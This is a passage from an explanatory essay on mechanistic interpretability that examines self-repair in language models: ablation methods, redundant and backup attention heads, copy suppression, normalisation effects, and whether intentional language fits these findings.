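# Do language models organise their internals on purpose? Redundant neurons, self-repair and the limits of anthropomorphic language in interpretability

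## The claim that a network uses spare parts intentionally, and the background needed to judge it

In self-repair, other parts of a language model partly compensate for a part that researchers have switched off. The model's prediction then suffers less than the missing part's own contribution would lead them to expect. The observation comes from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which computations a trained neural network carries out, and where. Researchers have seen self-repair in small models such as OpenAI's GPT-2 small and in models with several billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets).

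Researchers often describe self-repair in the language of purpose. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) refers to "actively self-repairing computations" and names the effect after the monster that grows new heads. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes backup parts that "jump into action" when something disrupts the usual ones. Rushing and Nanda (2024), who switched off single parts of several models across ordinary text, put it most plainly in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*: "When we first found self-repair, we assumed that models were intentionally self-repairing."

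Rushing and Nanda then gave up the assumption. Some of the repair came from normalisation, a routine rescaling step unrelated to damage, which led them to warn that self-repair in general may be a by-product of some other mechanism. They did not claim to have shown this for all self-repair. They estimated that normalisation accounts for at most about 30% of the repair on average, so most of the effect still lacks such an explanation.

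The choice of word matters because it changes what a researcher expects the network to do next. If a network really aimed to keep its answer right, then damaging the part that made up for the first damage should cause another substitute to take over, if the network has one, and the method of damage should make little difference. If the rescaling step produces the effect, repair should disappear as soon as the researcher freezes the rescaling. If some parts oppose others all the time, removing a part also removes what its opponent was working against, and repair should stop once no opposition is left.

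This question also matters to engineers, who make language models cheaper to run by rounding their weights or deleting parts, and who may assume that a large model will tolerate this if a small one does. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) compared six models of the Pythia family, which were trained on the same data in the same order. They matched the damage to each model at 0.5 logits, a logit being the score a model gives a possible next word before it turns scores into probabilities. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, compensated for the whole loss. In the largest, with 12 billion, about 0.38 of the 0.5 logits still showed at the output. Someone who thought the small model intended to protect its answer probably wouldn't have expected the large one to protect it less.

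Researchers still disagree about what happens when a damaged network seems to repair itself. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the apparent repair is the release of an opposition already present in the undamaged network. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, describe dormant backups that matter only after the main parts are removed. Following the dispute requires some knowledge of how a network is built.

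### From text to a prediction

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). The models discussed here are transformers, and the usual way of analysing them comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The model turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a very large one. That vector is the start of the residual stream, the running sum that every later part of the network reads from and writes to. "Reading" is shorthand for multiplying the current vector by a matrix of weights, and "writing" for adding a new vector to the sum.

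Each layer makes two additions. In the notation of McGrath and colleagues,

$$z^{l} = z^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l},$$

where $z^{l}$ is the residual stream after layer $l$, $a^{l}$ is the output of that layer's attention heads and $m^{l}$ is the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron).

Attention heads move information between positions in the text. For example, a competent model continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In GPT-2 small, three heads that researchers call name movers do much of this work. They read from the position of "Mary" and add a vector at the end of the sentence that raises that name's score. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and each adds its output to the stream.

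An MLP works on one position at a time and consists of neurons. Each neuron computes one number from the current residual stream, multiplies a fixed vector by that number and adds the result to the stream. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons in each layer, and Meta's Llama-7B has 11,008. Neurons, heads and whole layers all count as components because a researcher can measure or replace the output of each one separately. The claim is about redundant neurons, but much of the evidence comes from experiments on heads and layers.

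After the last layer the model normalises the residual stream: it divides the vector by a number $\sigma$ that grows with the vector's length. (Similar steps come before each layer.) It then multiplies the result by a matrix that has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and this gives the logits. Because the final residual stream is a sum, the logit of a token $v$ is a sum as well:

$$\text{logit}_v = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sum_i w_v \cdot C_i .$$

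Here $C_i$ is the output of component $i$ and $w_v$ is the row for token $v$, with some constants left out. Each component contributes its own term to the sum, and all the terms are divided by the same number.

The by-product that changed Rushing and Nanda's minds comes from that divisor, $\sigma$. When a researcher removes a head whose output points roughly the same way as the rest of the stream, the vector gets shorter and $\sigma$ shrinks, so every remaining entry grows. In Rushing and Nanda's example, the old divisor is 1.02 times the new one, so a gap of 10 logits between two tokens grows to 10.2. That increase is enough to hide a good part of what a typical head contributes, and it happens without any change in the output of another neuron or head.

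Training sets a language model's weights by having it predict the next token over a very large body of text. A loss function measures how far each prediction is from the token that actually followed, and gradient descent repeatedly calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss and makes those changes. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, write the objective as minimising $\mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{M}(X),Y)$, the average loss of the model $\mathcal{M}$ over inputs $X$ and correct continuations $Y$. The loss depends only on predictions, so two networks that predict equally well have the same loss even if they divide the computation differently among their components.

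Researchers run self-repair experiments after training, when the weights no longer change, so the network does not learn from the damage. Any compensation must arise within a single pass through the layers, from weights set before the researcher intervened. The comparison with an injured animal is poor in this respect, because an animal can heal or relearn over weeks.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

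Ablating a component means replacing its output with something else and letting the rest of the network run. For example, a researcher might ablate one head to learn what it contributes when the model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Three kinds of replacement are common.

Zero ablation replaces the head's output with a vector of zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over many texts. Resample ablation replaces it with the head's output on another text. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend a closely matched text, such as "The Louvre is in", because it changes the landmark but keeps the language, the grammar and the fact that the sentence concerns a location. Rushing and Nanda instead pick a text at random from the kind the models saw in training, so that the new output will usually not favour the right answer.

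Zero ablation and mean ablation remove different things. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a paper on attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into its average and its variation around that average. It notes that zero ablation removes both, whereas mean ablation removes only the variation. A head that added nearly the same vector to every text would therefore look useless under mean ablation but might look vital under zero ablation. Heimersheim and Nanda also observe that an activation of zero has no special meaning, so zero is not a neutral baseline.

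Another complication affects talk of a network "responding" to a loss. Li and Janson point out that a replacement can do harm in two ways. It deletes information that later components would have used, and it can distort what those components compute by supplying a value that belongs to a different text or to no text, which they call spoofing. To separate the two effects, they searched for the constant replacement that does the least harm. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, for the median component, that constant caused only 11.1% of the damage from zero ablation, 33.0% of the damage from mean ablation and 17.7% of the damage from resample ablation. Li and Janson are recommending their own method, but the inference is strong. Their constant contains no information about the text either, so the extra damage under the older methods cannot come from missing information.

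Rushing and Nanda raise the same worry about repair. An ablation may produce a combination of internal values that no text could produce, and training did nothing to make the network behave sensibly in such a state. The effect can depend on the type of ablation. For one late head in a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, on the tokens where the head contributed most, the normalising divisor shrank in every case under zero ablation, in 98.75% of cases under mean ablation and in 90.66% under resample ablation. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation, or freezing the divisor at its undamaged value. Ahmad and colleagues go further and treat all three methods as the same disturbance, applied in uncontrolled amounts that vary from text to text.

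### Direct and total effect

Self-repair is a gap between a component's direct effect and its total effect on a logit. The direct effect is what the component's own output adds to the logit with every other component held fixed, which is the component's entry in the sum in the formula above. The total effect, which an ablation measures, is the change in the logit when a researcher alters the component and lets all later components change in response.

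An invented example shows how the two can differ. Head A adds 0.5 to the logit of "Mary". A later component B, whose input includes A's output, subtracts 0.3. Everything else adds a total of 4.0, and the divisor stays constant.

| | Intact network | A removed, all else fixed | A removed, B free to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Component B | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Everything else | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
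| Logit of "Mary" | 4.2 | 3.7 | 4.0 |

The middle column gives the direct effect. If A were removed and nothing else changed, the logit would fall by 0.5. When A is actually ablated, the logit falls by only 0.2, because B no longer subtracts anything. Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the component's direct effect, which here is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

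We cannot tell from the figure of 0.3 alone how it came about. If B had added nothing in the intact network and 0.3 after A was removed, the calculation would have given the same answer, but we would describe B quite differently.

The total effect can also exceed the direct effect. Early layers often have almost no direct effect but a large total effect, because later layers depend on their output. McGrath and colleagues reasonably expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect everywhere, because an ablation removes a component's own contribution and may also disrupt later components. But in a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual statements, they found that the total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most statements and layers.

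Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of ten heads in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, deliberately crudely, and measured the difference between the logits of the right name and the wrong one. The heads' direct contribution to that difference fell by 1.70 logits, but the difference fell by only 0.54. In GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues report that removing all three name movers changes a difference of 2.57 by only 0.28. A researcher who saw only the second result might conclude that the name movers hardly matter. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that when a component has a high direct effect and perfect repair, it becomes unclear what its "true effect" is.

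### Four readings of the claim

"The network intentionally uses redundant neurons" can mean at least four things. ("Redundant" means that the behaviour survives the loss of some neurons because others can support it.)

1. The network has a goal, such as getting the name right, and picks the spare neurons as a means to it.
2. Training put the neurons there, or kept them, because they do this job.
3. The neurons do in fact play this role in the finished network, whatever their history.
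4. Describing the network as if it had intentions is a useful way to predict what it will do.

Each of these claims needs different evidence. To show that a network has a goal and picks means to it, a researcher would have to find an internal state that represents the goal and show that altering this state changes which neurons contribute to the output. The claim about training is historical. It requires reason to think that the neurons' contribution to this job lowered the loss and that gradient descent produced or preserved them for that reason, which philosophers call a selected function. Interventions on the finished network can establish that the neurons have a present role, without any evidence about their history. Predicting behaviour in terms of goals is a strategy the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, and it is useful if its forecasts turn out better than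 those from a plainer description.

A mechanism can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others. Normalisation offsets part of the loss when an attention head is removed, so it plays a role in repair. But engineers write normalisation into the architecture before training starts, so gradient descent did not put it there to repair anything.

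## Redundancy: what it means for neurons or heads to be spare

The claim that a network intentionally uses redundant neurons assumes that some neurons are redundant. Researchers can test that assumption by removing components, whatever they think about intention. But people call a neuron or a head redundant for several reasons, and evidence for one can be poor evidence for another.

### Four conditions that share one name

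Suppose two attention heads, A and B, are active when a model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They hold *duplicated information* if someone could work out the answer, "Mary", from either head's output alone. This doesn't by itself make either head spare. If later layers read only A's copy, removing A will hurt the model's performance even though B still holds the same information.

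*Dispensability* means that removing a component barely hurts the model's performance. If A keeps track of commas while B supplies the name, a researcher can remove A and the model will still predict "Mary". Nothing has taken over from A, because A had no part in the task. A may still matter a great deal on other text. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) think it unlikely that training would select for perfectly redundant parts. They think it more likely that parts will look redundant to someone who studies only part of the training data.

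In *either-or support*, either of two components is enough on its own. A and B both supply the name, and a later component needs it from only one of them. The model still makes the prediction if A or B is removed, but not if both are. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls this an OR gate and contrasts it with an AND gate, where the later component needs both inputs, and an ADDER gate, where each input contributes its own amount.

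A *dormant backup* contributes nothing while the main component works, so B supplies the name only once A is gone. Philosophers of causation call this preemption, and they call the either-or case overdetermination. Both are a problem for the idea, which the philosopher David Lewis made precise, that an effect depends on a cause if the effect would not have happened without it. If A and B are each enough to produce the answer, the answer depends on neither in this sense. Mueller (2024) points out in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that most causal methods in interpretability use this test, so they systematically miss causes when either of two is enough to produce the effect.

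Either-or support and dormant backups are redundancy in the strict sense used earlier, because other components preserve the behaviour when one is removed. Duplicated information counts as redundancy only if later layers can use either copy, and a dispensable component is redundant only if something else can perform its function.

Superposition differs from redundancy, although it also involves several neurons contributing to the same function. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, define it as representing more features than there are dimensions, where a feature is a property of the text that most people would recognise. For example, a network might have two neurons and three features to store. French text activates the first neuron, legal text activates the second, and computer code activates both. Without the first neuron, the network can no longer detect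 French or distinguish code from legal text. This network has fewer neurons than features, whereas a redundant one has more neurons than its task requires. In models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, Gurnee and colleagues found many neurons in the early layers that each respond to many unrelated phrases. Such a neuron could be dispensable for one phrase and necessary for another, so a network can show both superposition and redundancy.

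### The interaction measure

A researcher can look for redundancy by comparing the loss of two components together with the loss of each alone. Let $D(A)$ be the fall in the logit of the right answer when the researcher removes A, and $D(A,B)$ the fall when both are gone. The interaction is

$$I(A,B) = D(A,B) - D(A) - D(B).$$

In the invented cases below, the two heads together are always worth 2.0 logits.

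| Arrangement | Fall without A | Fall without B | Fall without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent contributions | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Duplicates, later layers add both copies | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Duplicates, later layers read only A | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Either-or support | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| B is a dormant backup for A | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Both needed | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −2.0 |

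The last column depends on how later layers use the copies, not on duplication itself, so two heads that carry the same name can be as independent as two that carry different things. The measure also gives the same result for either-or support and for a dormant backup. To tell them apart, a researcher has to check what B adds to the logit while A is still in place.

A positive interaction doesn't prove that B can stand in for A, either. In the earlier example, head A adds 0.5 to the logit of "Mary" and component B, which reads A's output, subtracts 0.3. Removing A lowers the logit by 0.2, removing B raises it by 0.3, and removing both lowers it by 0.2. The interaction is 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.3, although B never supports the answer. The warning sign here is that removing B alone raises the logit.

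In the opposite test, the researcher gives the model a corrupted text, perhaps with different names, and restores one component's output to its value on the original text. If A and B are alternatives, restoring A alone brings the answer back. Chen and colleagues prove, for their idealised gates, that removal finds complete AND gates but not complete OR gates, and that restoration does the reverse, so they recommend using both. Most methods for tracing a network's computations rely on removal, so they tend to leave alternatives out.

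This affects how much we can conclude from older work on pruning, which means deleting parts of a network to make it smaller. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews that work. Michel and colleagues (2019) studied BERT, an earlier language model from Google, by zeroing its 144 heads one at a time, and found that most contributed little. Voita and colleagues (2019) gave each head a learned on-off switch and trained the model to use fewer heads. Dalvi and colleagues (2020), whom Mueller cites for the view that redundancy is common, also looked for redundancy among individual neurons.

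These studies made a good case that many components are dispensable, but they are weaker evidence of redundancy in the strict sense. If removing one head has little effect, that head may do nothing for the task, or another head may do the same thing. Kadem and Zheng note that only removing both heads would distinguish these cases. Voita and colleagues' method selects heads during training, so the rest of the network may be able to adjust its weights, whereas the weights are frozen in self-repair experiments.

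### The name movers of GPT-2 small

The best-documented backups are for the task in the Mary-and-John sentence, which Wang and colleagues call indirect object identification (IOI) because the model has to name the person who receives the drink. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the wrong one's.

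Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers a third group, the name movers, away from "John" so that they copy the other name. The three name movers are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, labelled by layer and then by number within the layer. When the researchers simulated each of these heads attending to a single name, its output put that name among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head.

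To check that they hadn't missed any copies, they removed all three name movers at once by mean ablation, using averages from sentences with the same template but three unrelated names. The margin fell by only 5%. When they measured every head's direct effect again, several heads contributed much more to the right name than before. They kept eight of these and named them backup name movers.

The exact number doesn't mean much, because Wang and colleagues chose the heads by a rule they describe as arbitrary. They kept heads with an effect above 2% that did not already belong to another group. Only four of the eight behave like the name movers. Two others attend to both names equally and copy both, and the last two attend mainly to "John", which a plain duplicate of a name mover would not do.

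Gong and colleagues found that removing the name movers reduced the margin of 2.57 logits by 0.28, or about 11%. This does not contradict the original 5%, because they used zero ablation and a single sentence template. In the intact model, the name movers' output contributed 2.52 logits to the margin. After their removal, the contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The contribution of the other 133 heads rose by about as much, from −0.77 to 0.39, which would fit Ahmad and colleagues' view that the removal releases an opposition already present.

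The evidence for redundancy comes from removing the two groups separately and then together.

| Heads removed | Separate effects, summed | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Removing a random set of the same size showed no such excess. Treating the two groups as the two components in the formula gives an interaction of 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72 logits.

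The effects in the first two rows are nearly additive, so a researcher who tested the name movers only against one another, or the backups only against one another, would have found no sign of redundancy in either group. To find it, researchers have to guess which heads to remove together, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of heads.

The eleven heads are only part of the mechanism. Without them the model keeps about half of its margin, and Gong and colleagues report that it still prefers the right name in 71% of sentences. Wang and colleagues found a similar limit with their full list of 26 heads. They removed the same heads from the whole model and from a version with only the listed heads active, then compared the results. The two versions agreed well for most choices of heads, but a search for cases where they disagreed found sets whose removal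 left them 3.09 logits apart, or 87% of the original margin. Those sets usually mixed heads of different types, and they had no ready interpretation.

### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation, reduces the guesswork. The researcher supplies a set of primary heads, here the three name movers, and the method ranks the other 141 heads by how much more each matters once the primary heads are removed.

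1. Run the intact model on 96 sentences and record the logits of all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary at the end of each.
2. Remove one candidate head, record how far every logit moves, and reduce these movements to a single number, the size of the head's effect.
3. Put the candidate back, remove the three name movers together, and record the logits again as a new reference.
4. Remove the candidate as well, and measure the size of its effect against the new reference.
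5. Subtract the size found in step 2 from the size found in step 4, and rank the candidates by the result.

In symbols, let $L_u$ be the list of logit changes from removing a candidate $u$ in the intact model, and $L'_u$ the list when the primaries are already missing. The candidate's score is

$$\text{score}(u) = V(L'_u) - V(L_u).$$

The size $V$ is the variance of those changes across the vocabulary, weighted by the probability that the intact model gives each token and averaged over sentences. If every logit moves by the same amount, $V$ is zero, because the probabilities stay the same.

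The subtraction removes whatever importance a head already had. With one primary head, the difference $L'_u - L_u$ is exactly the interaction defined above, computed for every token instead of one. With three primary heads, it is the sum of the candidate's interactions with every combination of them, which the researcher gets without testing each combination separately.

Gong and colleagues tested the ranking against the eight known backups. Their recovery score is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941. The best standard importance score from the intact model, a gradient-based estimate of each head's contribution, reached 0.665. Measuring effects only after the removal, without the subtraction, gave 0.758. Conditional co-ablation still scored between 0.941 and 0.974 under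 other kinds of ablation. Its score rose to 0.983 when the researchers froze the normalising divisor, so the rescaling step does not explain the result.

The score of 0.941 is less decisive because only eight of the 141 candidates are backups, and the method's top eight contained four of them. Some other measurements of the intact model also did much better than 0.665. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output rises and falls with that of the name movers gave 0.93. Ranking them by attention to the right name gave 0.96, but this requires knowing beforehand what a name mover does. Someone with a good idea of what to look for can still find most of these backups without removing anything.

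The test is also somewhat circular. Wang and colleagues identified the eight heads by removing the name movers and seeing which other heads became more important, and conditional co-ablation works in a similar way. Gong and colleagues therefore used only the intact model to draw up a second list, made up of heads that attend to the right name and would copy it but contribute little. This list has five heads, three of them among the original eight. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on it, and ordinary single ablation scored 0.444. I find this result more convincing, although five heads are very few.

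Gong and colleagues used the wrong heads as a control to test whether any damage of the same size would bring out the same backups. They drew 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, harm to the margin and size of the shift in the output. When they used these as the primary set, recovery fell to about 0.40 on two fresh batches of sentences, compared with 0.944 and 0.934 for the real name movers. The eight heads' gain in importance therefore depends on the loss of the three name movers, not on just any disturbance.

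There is less evidence from outside this circuit, because no other model has a documented list of backup heads. Across four groups of heads in GPT-2 small, the correlation between a head's score and how much repair it provided averaged only 0.123. In eight other models, the researchers removed the heads most involved in continuing repeated sequences, then ten more that the method had picked. In all eight, removing those ten did more further damage than removing ten random heads. But in three of them, removing ten heads picked by ordinary single ablation did even more.

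### Why a backup can look idle

Gong and colleagues also prove that importance scores from the intact model can fail completely. Let $q$ be 1 when the primary heads are present and 0 when they are missing. Let $b$ be the activation of a backup and $n$ that of an irrelevant head, both equal to 1 unless a researcher sets them to 0. The output is

$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \left[q + (1-q)\,b\right]w,$$

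where $w$ is the contribution that favours the right answer. The irrelevant head does not appear in the formula.

While the primaries are present, $q$ is 1 and the bracket equals 1 whatever the value of $b$. Removing the backup or changing it slightly has no effect, so its gradient is zero. The same holds for the irrelevant head. Any score based only on a head's own activation, its gradient and the effect of removing it must therefore be the same for both heads. Once the primaries are gone, $q$ is 0 and the bracket equals $b$. Removing the backup now deletes $w$, while removing the irrelevant head still has no effect.

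The proof shows that such a case is possible, but not that real backups are like this. The eight heads in GPT-2 small contribute 0.57 logits in the intact model. The proof also doesn't apply to the method based on shared rises and falls, because that method compares heads with one another.

The bracket in the formula is the arithmetic version of "q or b", so swapping the two letters leaves it unchanged. Which one counts as the main part and which as the spare therefore depends on which the researcher removes first. The backup's activation is 1 both before and after the researcher removes the primaries, and only the effect of removing the backup changes.

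Redundancy describes how the output depends on one component given the state of another, and the same dependence can have very different origins. Head 10.6, one of the eight backups, contributes 0.07 logits to the margin in the intact model and 0.21 after the name movers are removed. Training might have kept the head because it compensates when the name movers fail. It might equally have shaped the head to copy names in some other kind of sentence, in which case its usefulness here is accidental. Removing heads from the trained network would give the same numbers in both cases.

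## Compensation: whether other components respond to damage or were already opposing

Compensation is a change in what the remaining components do after a loss, whereas redundancy concerns whether the behaviour survives it. If a researcher removes an attention head and the logit of the right answer falls by less than the head's direct effect, some other contribution to that logit must have risen. An idle component may have started to contribute, or a component that had been lowering the logit may have stopped. People who say that a network repairs itself usually mean the first case, but much of the evidence fits the second.

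### Erasure and takeover

McGrath and colleagues describe the two cases with a toy network. A first component outputs $x$, which normally equals the input $u$. A second component contributes $f$, and the output is $y = x + f(x,u)$. Two choices of $f$ leave $y$ unchanged when a researcher sets $x$ to zero:

$$f = -x \quad \text{(erasure)}$$

$$f = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u \\ u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \quad \text{(self-repair)}$$

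Suppose $u$ is 2. Under erasure, the second component contributes −2 before the removal and 0 after it, so $y$ is always 0. Under self-repair, it contributes 0 before and 2 after, so $y$ is always 2. The second component's contribution rises by 2 in both cases, and only its value before the damage distinguishes them. The self-repair rule is also more demanding, because it has to compare $x$ with $u$, whereas the erasure rule only needs $x$.

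Erasure in real networks is usually partial, as in the earlier example of head A and component B. In Rushing and Nanda's version, an early component adds $x$ to a logit, and a later one that reads its output adds $-0.7x$. Removing the early component also removes the later one's $-0.7x$, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$ and the usual calculation gives $0.7x$ of self-repair. But nothing in the network detected a loss, because the later component multiplied its input by −0.7 both before and after the removal.

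Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. It requires a causal link between the two components. If both only respond to a third component, removing the first leaves the $-0.7x$ in place, and the logit falls by the full $x$.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues found signs both that some components respond to damage and that others were already opposing the damaged component, in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one that stops just before naming the sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they recorded each layer's direct effect on the most likely next token. They then replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts and recorded the direct effects again. Compensation is the sum of the changes in the later layers' direct effects. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches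 off parts of a network during training, so dropout can't explain the compensation here.

In the worked examples in *The Hydra Effect*, one of which removes attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more after the removal, while most other attention layers hardly changed. The effect is named for this response, which resembles the Hydra growing a new head. But the late MLP layers had already been lowering the logit of the most likely token, and after the removal they lowered it less.

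At middle layers the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Attention layers did more of the compensating when the researchers removed an early layer, and MLPs did more when they removed a late one. At layer 23 of 32, almost all of the compensation came from MLPs lowering the logit less, and hardly any came from components taking over from the missing part. Compensation also tracked the loss most closely at that layer, where a linear fit explained 92% of the variance across prompts.

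These experiments can't show what attention layer 20 was doing, because a layer's contribution is the sum of its heads' contributions. The total can rise because one head starts adding to it or because another stops subtracting from it. Researchers have to look at single heads and neurons to tell which happened.

### Copy suppression

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Copy Suppression*, found that one opposing head in GPT-2 small, head 10.7, lowers the logit of a token when earlier components predict it and it already appears in the text. Given "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers favour "love" as the next word because it has just appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and adds a vector that lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

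Analysis of the head's weights shows that, for 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to a token makes it one of the ten whose logits the head lowers most. McDougall and colleagues also deleted everything the head does except copy suppression and ran the model on ordinary web text. The reduced head kept 76.9% of the original's effect on the model's predictions. This is an unusually complete account of one component, and it explains why a network might contain a head that lowers the right answer's logit on some tasks. The head makes the model less overconfident about repeating words, which improves its predictions on average.

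In some tasks, including the Mary-and-John task, the head works against the correct answer. The name movers raise the logit of "Mary", and head 10.7 then lowers it, though not by enough to change the prediction. When a researcher removes the name movers, there is much less of a prediction to suppress, so the head attends less to "Mary" and lowers its logit by less. McDougall and colleagues calculated each later component's share of the total rise in contribution. Head 10.7 and a similar head, 11.10, accounted for 39% of the self-repair.

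The backup name movers, by contrast, have no large negative contribution in the intact model and begin to contribute to the right name after the removal. McDougall and colleagues found that when the name movers copy a name, the negative heads attend to it more and lower its logit, while the backup heads attend to it less and so raise its logit less. Removing the name movers reverses both effects.

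The name movers' output therefore reduces the backups' attention to the right answer, but the backups don't themselves oppose that answer. Rushing and Nanda support this with an experiment in which they gave the backup heads the residual stream as the name movers normally read it, without anything the layers in between had added. The backups began to copy names, even though the researchers hadn't damaged the name movers' inputs. Rushing and Nanda also saw backups copying names in other kinds of text. So these heads can copy names in an undamaged network, and something that earlier layers add to the stream prevents them from doing so on this task.

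It is still partly unclear what that something is. McDougall and colleagues found that the part of the residual stream directly encoding the predicted name doesn't have a large effect on self-repair.

### Neurons and normalisation on ordinary text

Both studies used narrow tasks, whereas Rushing and Nanda looked for repair across ordinary training text, removing heads one at a time by resample ablation. They ran the one-billion-parameter Pythia model on a million tokens and repeated the experiment in other Pythia models, GPT-2 and Llama. On the 2% of tokens where a head's direct effect was largest, many heads in the later layers showed repair.

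The repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct effect, so the model did better without the head. For head 20.14 in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the size of the direct effect was not clearly related to the change in the logit. Erasure by a constant factor such as −0.7 would have restored the same share every time, so either the factor varies with the text or several mechanisms are involved. Rushing and Nanda concluded that no single clear explanation was likely.

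One mechanism they found involves a few neurons. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, they removed a head just before the last MLP layer, then picked the neuron in that layer that contributed most to the repair on each token. In most cases, this neuron had been lowering the right token's logit and lowered it less after the removal, as in the erasure example. In Llama-7B, the top neuron out of 11,008 alone made up for at least 10% of a removed head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases.

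However, the same neurons don't do this on every token. In the smaller Pythia model, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens where repair was largest, which makes a dedicated set of repair neurons unlikely, at least for that head. Anti-erasure also doesn't fully explain the MLP layer's behaviour. Roughly 40% of the neurons changed their contributions by small amounts that largely cancelled out. In Llama-7B, only the strongest repairing neuron had typically been lowering the logit beforehand.

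The second mechanism is the shrinking of the normalising divisor, $\sigma$. For a head with nothing after it except the final normalisation, Rushing and Nanda derive

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\sigma'$ is the divisor after the removal and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Take the earlier ratio of 1.02 between the divisors, and suppose that the head contributes 0.5 of a logit of 10. The first term is 0.2 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Division alone has restored 38% of the direct effect, although no other component has changed its output.

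Rushing and Nanda put the average size of this effect at about 30%. In their discussion they call this a share of the self-repair, but they measured it as a share of the head's direct effect. If a head's direct effect is 1.0 and the network restores 0.6 in total, normalisation that restores 0.3 accounts for 30% of the direct effect but half of the repair. The figure therefore doesn't show that most self-repair has some other cause.

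The figure is also rough. Rushing and Nanda used only the 2% of tokens where each head mattered most. They also capped each token's percentage at 0 and 100 because the raw ratios were often extreme. They note that the result may partly reflect normalisation restoring more than the whole direct effect in 30% of cases. They recommend treating it as a sign that the mechanism matters rather than as a precise estimate.

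### The dose axis

An ablation gives two measurements of a later component, one before the damage and one after. In a preprint, Ahmad and colleagues varied the damage in steps to see what happens in between.

The researchers gave four instruction-tuned models, one each from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, factual statements and asked whether each was true or false. Each true statement had a false twin that differed only in the fact it asserted. They kept only pairs the model judged correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs per model. They measured the margin, the average logit of the right answer's tokens minus that of the wrong answer's. They found that one or two neurons in each model, which they call the core, carry a little over half of this margin.

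An invented example shows how they define the dose. Suppose the core neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false twin. The midpoint, 4, gives no indication of which statement the model has read. The dose measures how far the neuron's activation is from that midpoint:

$$\lambda = \frac{v - m}{a - m}.$$

Here $a$ is the natural activation, $m$ is the midpoint and $v$ is the value the researcher sets. If the statement is true, setting the activation to 6 gives a dose of +1, which leaves the network intact. Setting it to 4 gives a dose of 0, which removes the signal, and setting it to 2 gives a dose of −1, which replaces the signal with its opposite.

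Ordinary ablations can also be measured on this scale. Setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of (0 − 4)/(6 − 4) = −2, which moves it twice as far towards "false" as a false statement would. For another pair, with activations of 5 and 4, the midpoint is 4.5 and zero ablation gives a dose of −9. Zeroing the same neuron can therefore give very different doses on different pairs. Mean ablation gives a dose close to 0 on average if the data contain as many true statements as false ones, but not for every pair. The dose from resample ablation depends on the text that supplies the replacement activation.

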